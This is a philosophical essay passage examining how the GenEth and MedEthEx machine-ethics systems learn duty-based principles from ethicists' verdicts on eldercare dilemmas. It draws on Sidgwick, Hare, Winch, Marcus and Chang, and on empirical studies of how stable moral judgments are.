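Time and probability affect a verdict but do not get a column. In their 2014 paper, the Andersons call them "meta-features" because they affect the values of features without being features themselves. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine an eldercare robot that reminds a resident to take a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this out of respect for his autonomy. Later, a doctor indicates that he will soon be in much pain without it. When he ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse. The list of duties is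 the same both times, but the second time, waiting would violate the duty to prevent harm.

### The duties of an eldercare robot

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute on an eldercare robot that chooses among six actions. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give it seven duties:

- to honour commitments
- to maintain its readiness
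- to minimise harm to the patient
- to maximise good to the patient
- to minimise non-interaction
- to respect autonomy
- to prevent immobility

The robot works out the scores from ten things it can perceive, such as a low battery, a refused medication, a lack of interaction or an ignored warning. In one example, three of the duties (harm, non-interaction and immobility) score 0 for every action, and the rest are as follows:

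| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. Compared with charging, reminding scores 2 higher on commitments and 2 lower on readiness. Compared with looking for a task, it scores 2 higher on commitments and 2 lower on doing good. Under the principle, the commitment evidently outweighs the competing duty in both conflicts.

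The longer list of duties covers more than the medication dilemma did. One duty, readiness, concerns the robot's state and matters to the patient only indirectly. The autonomy scale now goes down to at least −2, so notifying an overseer can count as a worse intrusion than warning the patient. Anderson and colleagues list the duties without the cases that led to them, so it isn't clear how many came from contradictions.

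The 2013 dialogue has a duty to maximise interaction, while the robot has a duty to minimise non-interaction. These are the same duty with the signs reversed. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the Andersons name interaction as a feature of the medication dilemma, but they list duties only for the other three features and print the three-clause principle from before Case 4. This may just be an editing mistake.

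### How good is the evidence?

Anderson and Anderson use the first three medication cases to validate GenEth. GenEth was given no duties, but it arrived at the three that MedEthEx had started with. It also produced a principle that the Andersons say gives answers equivalent to MedEthEx's for this dilemma. The thresholds do match, since a differential of 1 on harm or 3 on benefit is enough to justify stepping in under both principles.

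However, the match is only partial. MedEthEx had a wider scale for autonomy, and its principle never allowed a doctor to challenge a fully autonomous refusal. The Andersons note that the medication dilemma doesn't need such a wide range. As a result, GenEth's principle doesn't distinguish a fully autonomous refusal from a less autonomous one, so it loses that protection, and any harm justifies notifying the overseer. The Andersons also knew which principle they were trying to recover. The exercise therefore shows that the dialogue can reach a known result from a few suitable cases, but not that someone without that knowledge would choose the same cases or name the same features.

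The second piece of evidence is the comparison with five ethicists described earlier, which Anderson and Anderson call an Ethical Turing Test. Turing's original test counts a machine as intelligent if people mistake its answers for a person's, whereas a machine passes this one if enough of its verdicts match those of ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The four ethicists from outside the project disagreed with GenEth on three, three, four and seven questions. Excluding the project's own ethicist lowers agreement from 88% to 85% (95 of 112 answers).

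A bigger limitation is that the test included training cases. GenEth's principles fit those cases by design, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the verdicts used in training. Only 11 of the 28 questions tested GenEth on verdicts it had not been given. Excluding the project's ethicist, those 11 questions produced 44 answers across four domains.

The most contested domain was refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had handled. In 2009 the Andersons explained that they had begun with a medical dilemma partly because biomedical ethics has more consensus than other areas. After the test, they wrote that a machine was less likely to be used for this kind of decision anyway, because such decisions are ethically sensitive.

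Hooker and Kim object to the whole approach because it relies on ethicists' intuitions, which they think are no more reliable than other people's. They say in a footnote that the review they cite as support looks at whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs and doesn't study their intuitions directly. But the medication dialogue depends on the ethicist for much more than verdicts, which are all that the Ethical Turing Test checked. The ethicist also names the features, confirms or rejects the duties, chooses between a wider scale and a new feature, and rescores old cases.

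Neither piece of evidence shows whether independent experts would name the same duty, and agreement on verdicts can't show this either. Suppose a second ethicist looked at the patient who doesn't respond and named a risk of harm instead of a lack of interaction. Notifying would score +1 on harm and not notifying −1, so the case would be (2, 2, −2) on the original three duties. The three-clause principle already covers that tuple and excludes its reverse. The second ethicist would give the same verdict as the first without any duty to maximise interaction, and a test that compares only verdicts would count the two as agreeing.

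A direct test would be to give Cases 2 and 4 to several ethicists separately and ask each what makes the difference. GenEth could record the answers, since the Andersons say it can show whether a disagreement is about features, their degrees or their relative weights.

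## Must two dilemmas differ if their verdicts differ?

Asking an ethicist what makes the difference between two dilemmas only makes sense if there is one. GenEth's designers assume there is. According to Anderson and Anderson, if two cases are ethically identical, an action cannot be right in one while the comparable action is wrong in the other. So if both verdicts are correct, there is some difference that "must be revealed". The argument has four steps:

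1. Both verdicts are correct.
2. Correct verdicts on two dilemmas cannot differ unless the dilemmas differ in some other way.
3. The two duty profiles show no difference.
4. So the profiles leave out something ethically relevant.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. They imply that the profiles leave out some difference, but not that the difference is relevant.

The Andersons call two cases "ethically identical" if they have the same ethically relevant features to the same degree. If this covers every feature that really matters, it is hard to deny that the verdicts must agree, but a program has no way to check whether two cases are identical. If it covers only the features entered so far, the program can check, but the verdicts may rightly differ because the list is incomplete.

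### Sidgwick, Hare and supervenience

Three ideas could support the claim that correct verdicts can't differ on their own, and it is easy to confuse them.

The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that if a kind of conduct is right for one person and wrong for another, their cases must differ in some way besides involving different people. He thought this principle of justice also applied to what one may do *to* different people, and that the difference must be a reasonable ground for treating them differently. Sidgwick says people accept unexplained variation in nature, but not in right and wrong. In his example, physics can explain why one region of space contains more matter than its neighbour only by pointing to an earlier arrangement that is just as arbitrary.

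Sidgwick thought the principle self-evident but admitted that it gives incomplete guidance. It only puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way they would complain about if it were done to them. GenEth's prompt puts a similar burden on the ethicist.

Under R. M. Hare's mid-twentieth-century thesis of universalizability, a judgment about an action is moral only if the speaker accepts a universal principle that entails it, given some true statement about the non-moral facts (summarised in Bennett, 1960, *Moral Argument*). Suppose an ethicist says that the reminder system ought not to have notified the overseer. On Hare's view, the ethicist must accept some principle from which this follows, and the principle can't mention a particular patient by name. If the ethicist then says that the system ought to notify the overseer in a second case, their principles must distinguish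 the two cases. This demand for consistency can't show that either verdict is correct, because someone with a terrible universal principle can also meet it.

Supervenience holds that two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, whether or not anyone has judged them. Hare also used the term, and gave the example of St Francis. If St Francis was a good man, then another man who was in the same circumstances, behaved in the same way and was like him in every other non-moral respect must also have been good. Philosophers who disagree about what moral facts are, or whether there are any, mostly accept some version of supervenience.

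| Idea | What it is about | What must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's principle of justice | how people may act and how others may treat them | something that is a reasonable ground for different treatment |
| Hare's universalizability | what a speaker is committed to | something that a universal principle the speaker accepts can pick out |
| Supervenience | the moral facts | some non-moral fact, however trivial |

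Supervenience is the hardest of the three to deny, but it requires the least. Sidgwick's principle is closest to what GenEth needs because it requires a good reason, but Sidgwick gives no test for what counts as one.

### Which difference matters?

Any two real dilemmas differ in countless ways. The patient who declines a medicine and the patient who doesn't respond have different names and rooms, and one may have slept worse. Supervenience requires only that dilemmas with different verdicts differ in some non-moral way, and we can be sure that they do without examining them.

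Suppose the two dilemmas differ in ten facts, and we turn one dilemma into the other by changing these facts one at a time. The verdict is "do not notify" at the start and "notify" at the end, so it must change at some step, assuming that the facts can vary separately and that every dilemma along the way has a verdict. At least one of the ten facts therefore affects the verdict for at least one combination of the others.

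But the step at which the verdict changes may depend on the order. Here is an invented example with only two facts:

| Patient's answer | Someone else at home? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| declines | yes | do not notify |
| does not respond | yes | do not notify |
| declines | no | do not notify |
| does not respond | no | notify |

Start from the top row and change the patient's answer first. The verdict stays the same until the other person leaves the house, so being alone looks like the missing feature. If the other person leaves first, the verdict changes only when the patient stops responding, so the lack of a response looks like the missing feature. Both descriptions are true, and supervenience does not favour either. With ten differences, there are 1,023 single facts and combinations of facts that an ethicist could name. (Particularists, who think that a fact can be a reason in one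 case and not in another, would expect this kind of dependence.)

GenEth therefore relies on the ethicist's sense of what matters both for the verdicts and for the explanation of why they differ. Even if supervenience is certain, that explanation may be wrong.

### Winch and Captain Vere

The best-known attack on the second step comes from Peter Winch's 1965 article *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements*, which discusses Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. A petty officer on a British warship falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting mutiny. Billy can't answer because of a speech impediment, and he strikes the man, who dies. Captain Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God, but naval law prescribes death, the country is at war, and the fleet has had recent mutinies. Vere persuades the court to convict Billy, who is then hanged.

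Winch said he could not have done what Vere did, because he would have found it morally impossible to condemn an innocent man. Yet he did not conclude that Vere acted wrongly. Winch wrote that if one person calls an act right for himself, and another in a situation that is not relevantly different calls it wrong for himself, "it can be that both are correct". He denied that an act becomes right merely because the agent thinks it is. His point was about the judgments people make when they have to decide what they themselves ought to do.

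The simplest reply is that Vere or Winch must have misjudged the situation. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) defends Winch against moral realists who would insist on this, and argues that nobody has refuted him. Neither man has obviously missed anything, since Vere knows that Billy is innocent and Winch knows what the law requires.

Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, replies that Winch's examples don't support his conclusion, because people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to provide an answer. She also argues that Vere faces a clash between a moral duty and a political one, not a moral dilemma. Reid (2019) responds to this argument in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere*. Alweiss's reading explains why Vere's decision is hard, but not how Winch and Vere could reach different verdicts and both be right, since Winch would face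 the same clash in Vere's place.

One could also reply that the two men differ in a relevant way, because condemning Billy was morally possible for Vere but not for Winch. If what is right for someone depends partly on what is morally possible for them, then the moral facts depend partly on that person's character. Supervenience then still holds, and so does Sidgwick's principle, which allowed for differences in people's natures as well as in their circumstances.

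This reply makes the principle much less useful, because if a "similar person" has to share one's whole moral character, there may be nobody to compare oneself with. Zaibert (2021), in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, also concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives in a sense, but calls this "neither an unqualified victory nor an inspiring result".

Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, discusses the version of the problem closest to GenEth's. He adapts Winch's example so that the two people broadly agree on which values are at stake, and asks whether they could still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. This resembles two identical profiles with opposite verdicts. Thomas first answers that they could not, because a person's reasons for acting depend on the values they see in the situation. But he finds Winch's description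 of the case compelling.

Thomas discusses an earlier solution by David Wiggins, who separated judgments about values, which are true or false, from practical decisions, which are not purely a matter of knowledge. Because there are many values and some have no common measure, they can leave open what someone should do. If Wiggins was right, even a complete and accurate profile would sometimes not settle the verdict. Thomas is more persuaded by Samuel Guttenplan's objection that if judgments about particular values are factual, comparisons between those values should be factual too.

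So Thomas looks for a solution in which values do determine reasons. He proposes that a moral judgment has two aspects. It is partly a belief about the values in a situation, much like a judgment about colour, which depends on human eyesight but stays stable from one person to another. It also guides the agent's own action, and this aspect depends more on the agent's point of view. Two people could then agree about the values and still differ about what each ought to do, because of a difference in perspective that a duty profile does not record.

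This objection is less serious for GenEth's medication dilemmas than it first seems. Winch was talking about what different agents ought to do, but in these dilemmas the reminder system is always the agent and only the patients differ. GenEth relies on Sidgwick's claim about what one may do *to* different people, which Winch's example doesn't address. The objection is more serious for MedEthEx, whose dilemma concerned a doctor, because two conscientious doctors might differ in the way Vere and Winch do. It could also affect GenEth if an ethicist answers by imagining what they could bring themselves to do, because that answer might be right for the ethicist but no guide to what a machine should do.

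### Symmetrical dilemmas

In her 1980 article *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus imagines that identical twins are in danger and she can save only one. Nothing favours either twin, so if she ought to save one, she ought to save the other for the same reason.

Many philosophers thought that such dilemmas showed a moral code to be inconsistent. Marcus disagreed, and compared a code to the rules of a simple card game. Two players turn up their top cards, black beats red, and high beats low. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two. But the cards could fall so that no conflict ever arose, and Marcus counts the rules as consistent for that reason. Likewise, a set of duties is consistent if people could fulfil all of them in some possible world, even if they can't in this one.

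On this view, both "she ought to save the first twin" and "she ought to save the second" can be true. Whichever twin she saves, her obligation to the other remains, much as Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes amends.

Marcus's defence works for duties but not for GenEth's verdicts. A verdict in GenEth is that one action is preferable to the other, and two actions can't each be preferable to the other in the same situation. The correct verdict about the twins is that neither action is preferable. GenEth has trouble with this answer. Both actions have the same degree on every duty, so if the ethicist picks a twin, the choice fails the program's plausibility check, and the program prompts the ethicist for what is missing, although nothing is. The ethicist could say that the first twin was closer to the door, but if that made no difference to the chance of a rescue,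 the program would turn an arbitrary choice into a duty.

### Ties and forced choices

The same thing can happen when the duties conflict. Take the patient who declines a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. Suppose, contrary to the Andersons' verdict, that notifying the overseer and leaving the patient alone are equally good. GenEth requires a preferred action for every case, so an ethicist who thinks either is permissible still has to pick one, and may pick the other in a similar case.

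Both choices would be acceptable, so both verdicts are correct, but only as answers to "What may the system do?" The program records them as answers to "Which action is preferable?" The first step of the argument is true if it refers to permissible choices, and the second if it refers to preferability, but the argument works only if both steps refer to the same thing.

How often would this produce a false contradiction? Suppose the ethicist picks notifying with probability p, independently each time. Two tied dilemmas with the same profile then get opposite answers with probability

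2p(1 − p).

The chance that the ethicist gives different answers to two tied dilemmas is 50% if they are equally likely to pick either action, and 18% if they pick notifying nine times out of ten. With five tied dilemmas and an even chance on each, all five answers agree with probability 1/16, so the chance of at least one contradiction is 94%. Asking for more cases usually helps a learning program, but here it makes a false contradiction more likely.

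GenEth's method already contains the means to avoid this. In a simple example with a single duty, Anderson and Anderson treat two actions with equal scores as negative cases, because neither is preferable to the other. An ethicist could do the same for a tie between conflicting duties. If the ethicist thought the two actions were tied for the patient who declines a small benefit, both (0, −2, 2) on harm, benefit and autonomy and its reverse, (0, 2, −2), would be negative cases. Together with the verdicts on the patient who would come to harm and the patient who would benefit considerably, they would fit a shorter principle:

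Δharm ≥ 1 or Δbenefit ≥ 3

Two ties never contradict each other, but a tie and a definite preference do if their dilemmas have the same tuple. It then makes sense to ask how the dilemmas differ.

### Parity

Ruth Chang's 2002 article *The Possibility of Parity* makes ties more complicated. If two actions are exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one should make it better than the other. But if the dilemma is changed so that the medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, an ethicist who couldn't choose between notifying and not notifying may still be unable to choose. In that case, the actions were never equal.

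Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared at all. Chang thinks they can. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and making one of them slightly more creative wouldn't change that. But Mozart is plainly more creative than some dreadful painter, so one can compare a composer with a painter. One can also imagine a series of slightly better painters that leads from the dreadful one to Michelangelo. Chang doubts that any of these small improvements could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. She says that they are on a par. (Critics can reply that "more creative" is simply vague, so that there is no sharp point at which comparison fails.)

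For a single dilemma, parity has the same effect as a tie. Either choice may be permissible, and two opposite choices don't show that anything is missing. But it conflicts with the way Anderson and Anderson describe a principle. In their account, a principle sorts actions into groups ranked by preference, and all the actions within a group are equally preferable. Suppose a system can choose among three actions:

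- notify, which brings the patient a small benefit
- notify more quickly, which brings a slightly larger one
- leave the patient alone

The faster notification is better than the slower one, but both are on a par with leaving the patient alone. No ranked set of groups fits these judgments, because leaving the patient alone would have to share a group with both notifications, which would put the two notifications in the same group although one is better. A rule that compares two actions at a time can handle parity by favouring neither, as it would for a tie. Parity is a problem only for the ranking, which matters for a robot that has to choose among many actions.

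### How people reason about like cases

People who notice that they have judged similar cases differently often reason in a way that resembles GenEth's dialogue. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning in their 2012 article *Moral Reasoning on the Ground*. It starts with opposite responses to two concrete cases that seem alike in every morally relevant respect. The responses may be beliefs, emotions or motives. For example, someone may be outraged by one act and indifferent to another just like it. The person then looks for a relevant difference or changes one of the responses.

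Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine relief is a familiar example. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes clean, but few think it wrong to spend money on themselves that could save a child abroad. Singer asks what the difference is. Someone who answers that the child in the pond is near and the other far away can then ask whether it would be all right to ignore a distant drowning child they could save by pressing a button. If not, distance alone can't be the difference, and they have to find another or change their judgment about the spending.

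Campbell and Kumar explain this with a dual-process model, in which quick, automatic reactions work alongside slower, deliberate thought. Deliberate thought can bring out the similarity between two cases, which may change the automatic reaction to one of them. On this account, people can notice that something is wrong without already having a universal principle. This makes the account more realistic than a simple reading of Hare, under which an ethicist who gives two verdicts must already accept a principle that explains them.

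It also partly supports GenEth's method, which relies on ethicists doing something that people already do. Campbell and Kumar think this kind of reasoning can justify a change of moral view as well as explain it. Whether the change is justified in a given case depends on whether the person has found the right difference.

In Campbell and Kumar's account, the two cases seem alike to the person judging them, whereas GenEth compares only the cases' scores. Even if the scores match, an ethicist may know that a patient who says no differs from one who says nothing, and may have judged them differently for that reason. In that case, the ethicist was consistent and only the record of the two cases was inconsistent. If the cases do seem alike to the ethicist, asking for a difference pressures them to invent one, and changing a verdict may be more honest.

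### One expert or two?

The argument is easiest to defend when a single ethicist has judged both dilemmas. The ethicist can then say whether they stand by both verdicts, and Hare's thesis applies, since the same person has to accept principles that fit both. (An ethicist whose verdicts are unstable may not have seen any difference at all.)

Hare's thesis doesn't help when two ethicists disagree about the same dilemma, because each may be consistently applying a different universal principle. Sidgwick observed that conscientious people continually disagree about what to do, even when each would be happy for everyone to follow their rule. He refused to conclude that they were all objectively right. On his view, everyone who judges a matter truly must agree with a correct judgment about what is right, so at least one of the two ethicists is mistaken. The first step of the argument therefore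 fails.

The Andersons are committed to much the same conclusion. In their 2009 essay, they consider what to do if ethicists disagree. They note that most ethicists reject relativism, the view that ethical dilemmas have no single correct answer, and that some disputes, such as the one over slavery, have ended in broad agreement. They hope that describing a contested dilemma precisely will help to resolve it, or at least show exactly where ethicists disagree. They think machines should probably not act in a contested area until there is a consensus.

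But when the Andersons explain in the same essay how contradictions lead to new features, they refer only to "ethicists" and don't say whether the same ethicist must judge both dilemmas.

This matters because two experts may each have judged only one of the dilemmas. Suppose Expert 1 says to notify in dilemma A, and Expert 2 says not to notify in dilemma B, which has the same profile. The difference could lie in the dilemmas or in the experts. To find out, one can ask each expert about the other dilemma as well:

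| Expert 1 on dilemma B | Expert 2 on dilemma A | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| do not notify | notify | both experts distinguish the dilemmas in the same way |
| notify | do not notify | the experts disagree, and neither distinguishes the dilemmas |
| do not notify | do not notify | only Expert 1 distinguishes the dilemmas |
| notify | notify | only Expert 2 distinguishes the dilemmas |

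After the first result, GenEth has the best grounds for asking what the profiles leave out, though even then the experts may name different features. After the second, a new feature wouldn't help, because the experts disagree about each dilemma. In the other two, one expert may have noticed something the other missed, or may have chosen arbitrarily between two permissible actions. It would make sense to ask that expert for a reason and see whether the other accepts it.

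## Should the expert change a verdict, refine a scale or add a duty?

When GenEth finds two dilemmas with the same scores and opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist for a changed verdict, a new feature, or a wider range of degrees for an existing feature. The ethicist may also have entered a degree wrongly, or may not know which action is preferable. The prompt that Anderson and Anderson describe offers neither explanation as an option, although users can edit and delete cases.

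| Repair | When it is right | What it costs | Does GenEth offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a verdict | one verdict was a mistake | bad guidance for similar cases if the verdict was right after all | yes |
| Correct a degree | someone scored a dilemma wrongly | little, but it is easy to abuse | only by editing the case |
| Widen a scale | the dilemmas differ in amount | old scores need checking, and more dilemmas become possible | yes |
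| Add a feature | the dilemmas differ in kind | every old case needs a new score, and many more dilemmas become possible | yes |
| Record no verdict | the ethicist can't tell | the system has no guidance | no |

Changing a verdict can have bad consequences, even though it seems the simplest option because it leaves the duties and scales alone. In one example, the ethicist's verdict was "notify" for a patient who declined a medicine that would end his debilitating symptoms, but "do not notify" for a patient who declined a little extra comfort. Changing the first verdict to "do not notify" would have made the system leave every such patient with his symptoms. Changing the second to "notify" would have left no case in which autonomy took priority.

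One drawback of refining a scale or adding a duty is that it increases the number of possible dilemmas. With three duties scored from −1 to +1, and one action's scores always the negative of the other's, there are 13 possible dilemmas in which the actions differ (counting a dilemma and its reverse as one). Widening one scale to run from −2 to +2 raises the number to 22, and adding a fourth duty instead raises it to 40. Doing both raises it to 67, as in the medication example, where the ethicist judged only four of the dilemmas.

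Widening a scale also casts doubt on old scores, because a 1 on a scale that stops at 1 may mean "a fair amount" or "as much as possible". In the driving case with the hay bale, where a vehicle may run into the driver from behind, Anderson and Anderson widened the harm scale and gave the two actions +2 and −2. In another case, someone is standing in front of the car and the driver hasn't begun to brake, yet the scores for harm are only +1 and −1. They don't explain why hitting a pedestrian should count for less. The lower scores don't change any of their six verdicts, but they could matter if a later case required autonomy to outweigh a small harm but not a large one.

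Recording no verdict would fit the Andersons' view that machines should keep out of contested areas. Deleting the disputed cases from GenEth would not be enough, because a principle applies to every possible tuple, including those of the deleted cases. The system would need a separate list of profiles for which it must ask a person.

### When a wider scale can't help

GenEth on its own rules out a repair in only one situation, the one that led to the duty to respect autonomy. If a case involves a single duty and the preferred action does worse on it, a wider scale can only increase the gap, so the program prompts for a new feature. The same reasoning applies to any number of duties if the preferred action does better on none of them.

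In other cases the ethicist chooses, but the form of GenEth's principles limits the choice more than the Andersons mention. In the clash over benefit, for example, the ethicist raised the benefit score for the patient with debilitating symptoms, so the two positive cases became (0, 4, −2) and (0, −2, 2) on harm, benefit and autonomy. These add up to (0, 2, 0), one of which is above zero, so by the test derived earlier a principle can fit both cases.

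If the ethicist had raised the score for the other patient instead, the positive cases would be (0, 2, −2) and (0, −4, 2), which add up to (0, −2, 0), and no principle would fit them. GenEth's check for contradictions would not detect the problem, because the tuples would no longer match. A new degree can resolve a clash only if it makes the preferred action look better than before in its own dilemma. So an ethicist who decides to widen the benefit scale knows which patient must get the higher number before considering either patient's symptoms.

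### Scores chosen to fit the verdict

This risks circular reasoning. If the ethicist raises a benefit from 1 to 2 only because the verdict was to notify, the higher value can't explain why the system should notify.

An ethicist with enough freedom over the scores could make almost any verdicts look principled. Suppose ten patients each decline a medicine that would do them some good. There are 1,024 possible sets of verdicts, and the ethicist can fit any of them by scoring the benefit at 2 where the verdict is to notify and at 1 elsewhere. The rule "notify if the benefit differential is at least 3" then matches all ten verdicts, but it can't predict an eleventh because the ethicist needs the verdict to choose the score.

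The Andersons' example is better than this, because someone who had never heard the verdicts could tell that getting rid of debilitating symptoms is a greater benefit than a little extra comfort. The descriptions don't show that the right number is 2 rather than 3, but a principle can fit both verdicts with either number.

People who score both dilemmas without knowing the verdicts could provide independent support for a new degree. If five people each preferred one benefit to the other but chose at random, all five would pick the one the new degree requires only once in 32 times. A measure developed for another purpose, such as a clinical scale for pain, would also help. So would fixing the scale, scoring some new dilemmas on it, and only then asking for verdicts. In GenEth, by contrast, the same person supplies the scores and the verdict together.

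A new feature can be as circular as a new degree. An ethicist could distinguish any two dilemmas by naming a feature like "being a case for the overseer", which restates the verdict.

### Changing one feature at a time

The obvious way to test a proposed feature is to change only that feature and ask for another verdict. To test interaction, one would describe the same patient, medicine and benefit twice, with the patient saying no in one version and nothing in the other. Both descriptions should also settle anything else that silence might suggest, for instance by stating that the patient is awake and well. If the verdict still changes, interaction has some support. If it stops changing once the ethicist knows the patient is well, the ethicist was probably worried about his health.

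Philosophers have long used pairs like this. James Rachels used the best-known one in his 1975 article *Active and Passive Euthanasia* to examine whether killing is worse in itself than letting die. Smith will inherit money if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom his own cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

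Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Their motives and the outcomes were the same, so he concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. If killings are usually worse, that must be because of other things that tend to go with them, such as the killer's motives.

Shelly Kagan objected to this kind of argument in his 1988 article *The Additive Fallacy*. Such arguments assume that if a feature matters in itself, changing it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would follow if each feature added its own fixed amount to the moral status of an act, but features may combine in other ways. If they multiply, changing one makes no difference when another is zero. Self-defence is plausibly such a case. Someone may think killing is generally much worse than letting die, but see no moral difference between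 the victim of a murderous attack pushing the attacker into a pit and failing to warn him that it is there. So the verdict on Smith and Jones could be right without showing that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters.

Kagan's objection applies directly to GenEth, because GenEth's principles don't add duties up. Under the final medication principle, if a patient will come to harm without his medicine, the system should notify the overseer whether or not he objects. A test that varied only autonomy here would suggest that autonomy is irrelevant. But if the patient would only lose a little comfort, the same test would show that autonomy matters, because the system should not notify the overseer if he objects, whereas the principle favors neither action if autonomy isn't involved.

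An unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence against a feature. A changed verdict is more useful because it shows that the feature matters in at least one setting, which may be enough to separate the two dilemmas that clashed. It doesn't show that the feature matters in every setting or always in the same direction, though GenEth will treat it that way once it becomes a duty. To check whether the feature interacts with harm, benefit and autonomy, one could set each of these three at two levels and ask two questions in each of the eight resulting settings, for sixteen in total.

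A feature can also matter without carrying enough weight to change the verdict. Rachels could ask how badly each man behaved, but an expert using GenEth judges only which action is preferable. The feature's effect is easiest to detect when the two actions are nearly balanced to begin with, but these are also the dilemmas on which people are most likely to change their answers for no apparent reason.

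### The same question on another day

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports what happens when people judge the same dilemma repeatedly. Participants read lists of facts about two fictional patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up repeatedly, with the patients switched between left and right and the facts reordered.

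The larger of their two studies had 52 participants, after they excluded people who had answered too few questions. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy choices and between 86% and 88% of the time on three difficult ones. Only five of the 52 answered all six choices the same way every time. The smaller study, with 19 participants, used fewer facts about each patient, and answers to the difficult choices were somewhat more stable.

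The experiment is a good comparison for GenEth because the participants knew only the listed facts about the patients. Both showings of a choice had exactly the same features, so a changed answer could not indicate a missing feature. A program given both answers would still report a contradiction and prompt for a difference between the cases. Given the average stability and its spread among participants, two answers to the same difficult choice would conflict about one time in five, and two answers to the same easy choice about one time in eighty.

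Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants took longer on average to give unusual answers to the difficult choices than usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one such choice). When a window asked them to confirm a choice, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's other choices to estimate how much priority that person gave to each patient. Answers tended to be less stable when the two priorities were closer.

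In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in which 404 participants each completed three to five sessions and saw eight facts about each patient. Participants changed their answers to repeated choices about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when there were more trade-offs. Over the sessions, some participants relied on fewer facts, while others kept using many but changed how much weight they gave each one.

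A change of this last kind could produce opposite verdicts on one profile even if the list of duties were complete. The change might be an improvement, or it might be random. Similarly, someone who starts to use fewer facts may be tired or may have worked out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations by looking at choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons. GenEth asks for a reason, but its prompt offers changing the case description as the only alternative to changing a verdict. An ethicist who cares more about autonomy than they did last week can only report this by revising last week's verdict.

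People might also change their answers because they have thought harder. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave participants the same dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying that they should not. A blog post about the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into the third. The researchers found no evidence that the changes were often due to reasons or reflection. So if the ethicist's second verdict differs from the first, it is worth asking a third time before treating the second as an improvement.

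### Are philosophers more consistent?

The kidney studies used members of the public, and ethicists might do better. The best evidence on this comes from studies of order effects, in which people's judgment of a case depends on which case they saw before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

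Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect in a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, somebody can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor.

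Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when participants saw the switch story first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Only 24% of participants rated pushing and switching equally when they saw the switch first, compared with 45% when they saw the push first. Philosophers showed about the same shift as everyone else.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and received instructions to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over their answers, but the order effect was no smaller. It was no smaller either among philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion about these problems. Among 99 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two stories equally when the switch came first, and 56% when it came second.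 (The effect looks larger than for other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between saving some people for sure and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, but 79% chose it when equivalent options described how many would die.

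GenEth could be vulnerable to a similar effect, because an ethicist can often describe the same fact as a harm or as a missed benefit. In the medication example, preventing any harm justifies overriding the patient's wishes, but providing a small benefit doesn't. If the ethicist describes missing a little comfort as a small harm, the recommendation reverses.

These experiments compared groups who saw different versions, so they don't show directly how many individuals would have changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism of earlier framing research in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and argue for testing the same people on both versions. It may also be reasonable to change some judgments after seeing another case, since one case can draw attention to something in the next. But that would not explain why people who start with the push and people who start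 with the switch still disagree after seeing both.

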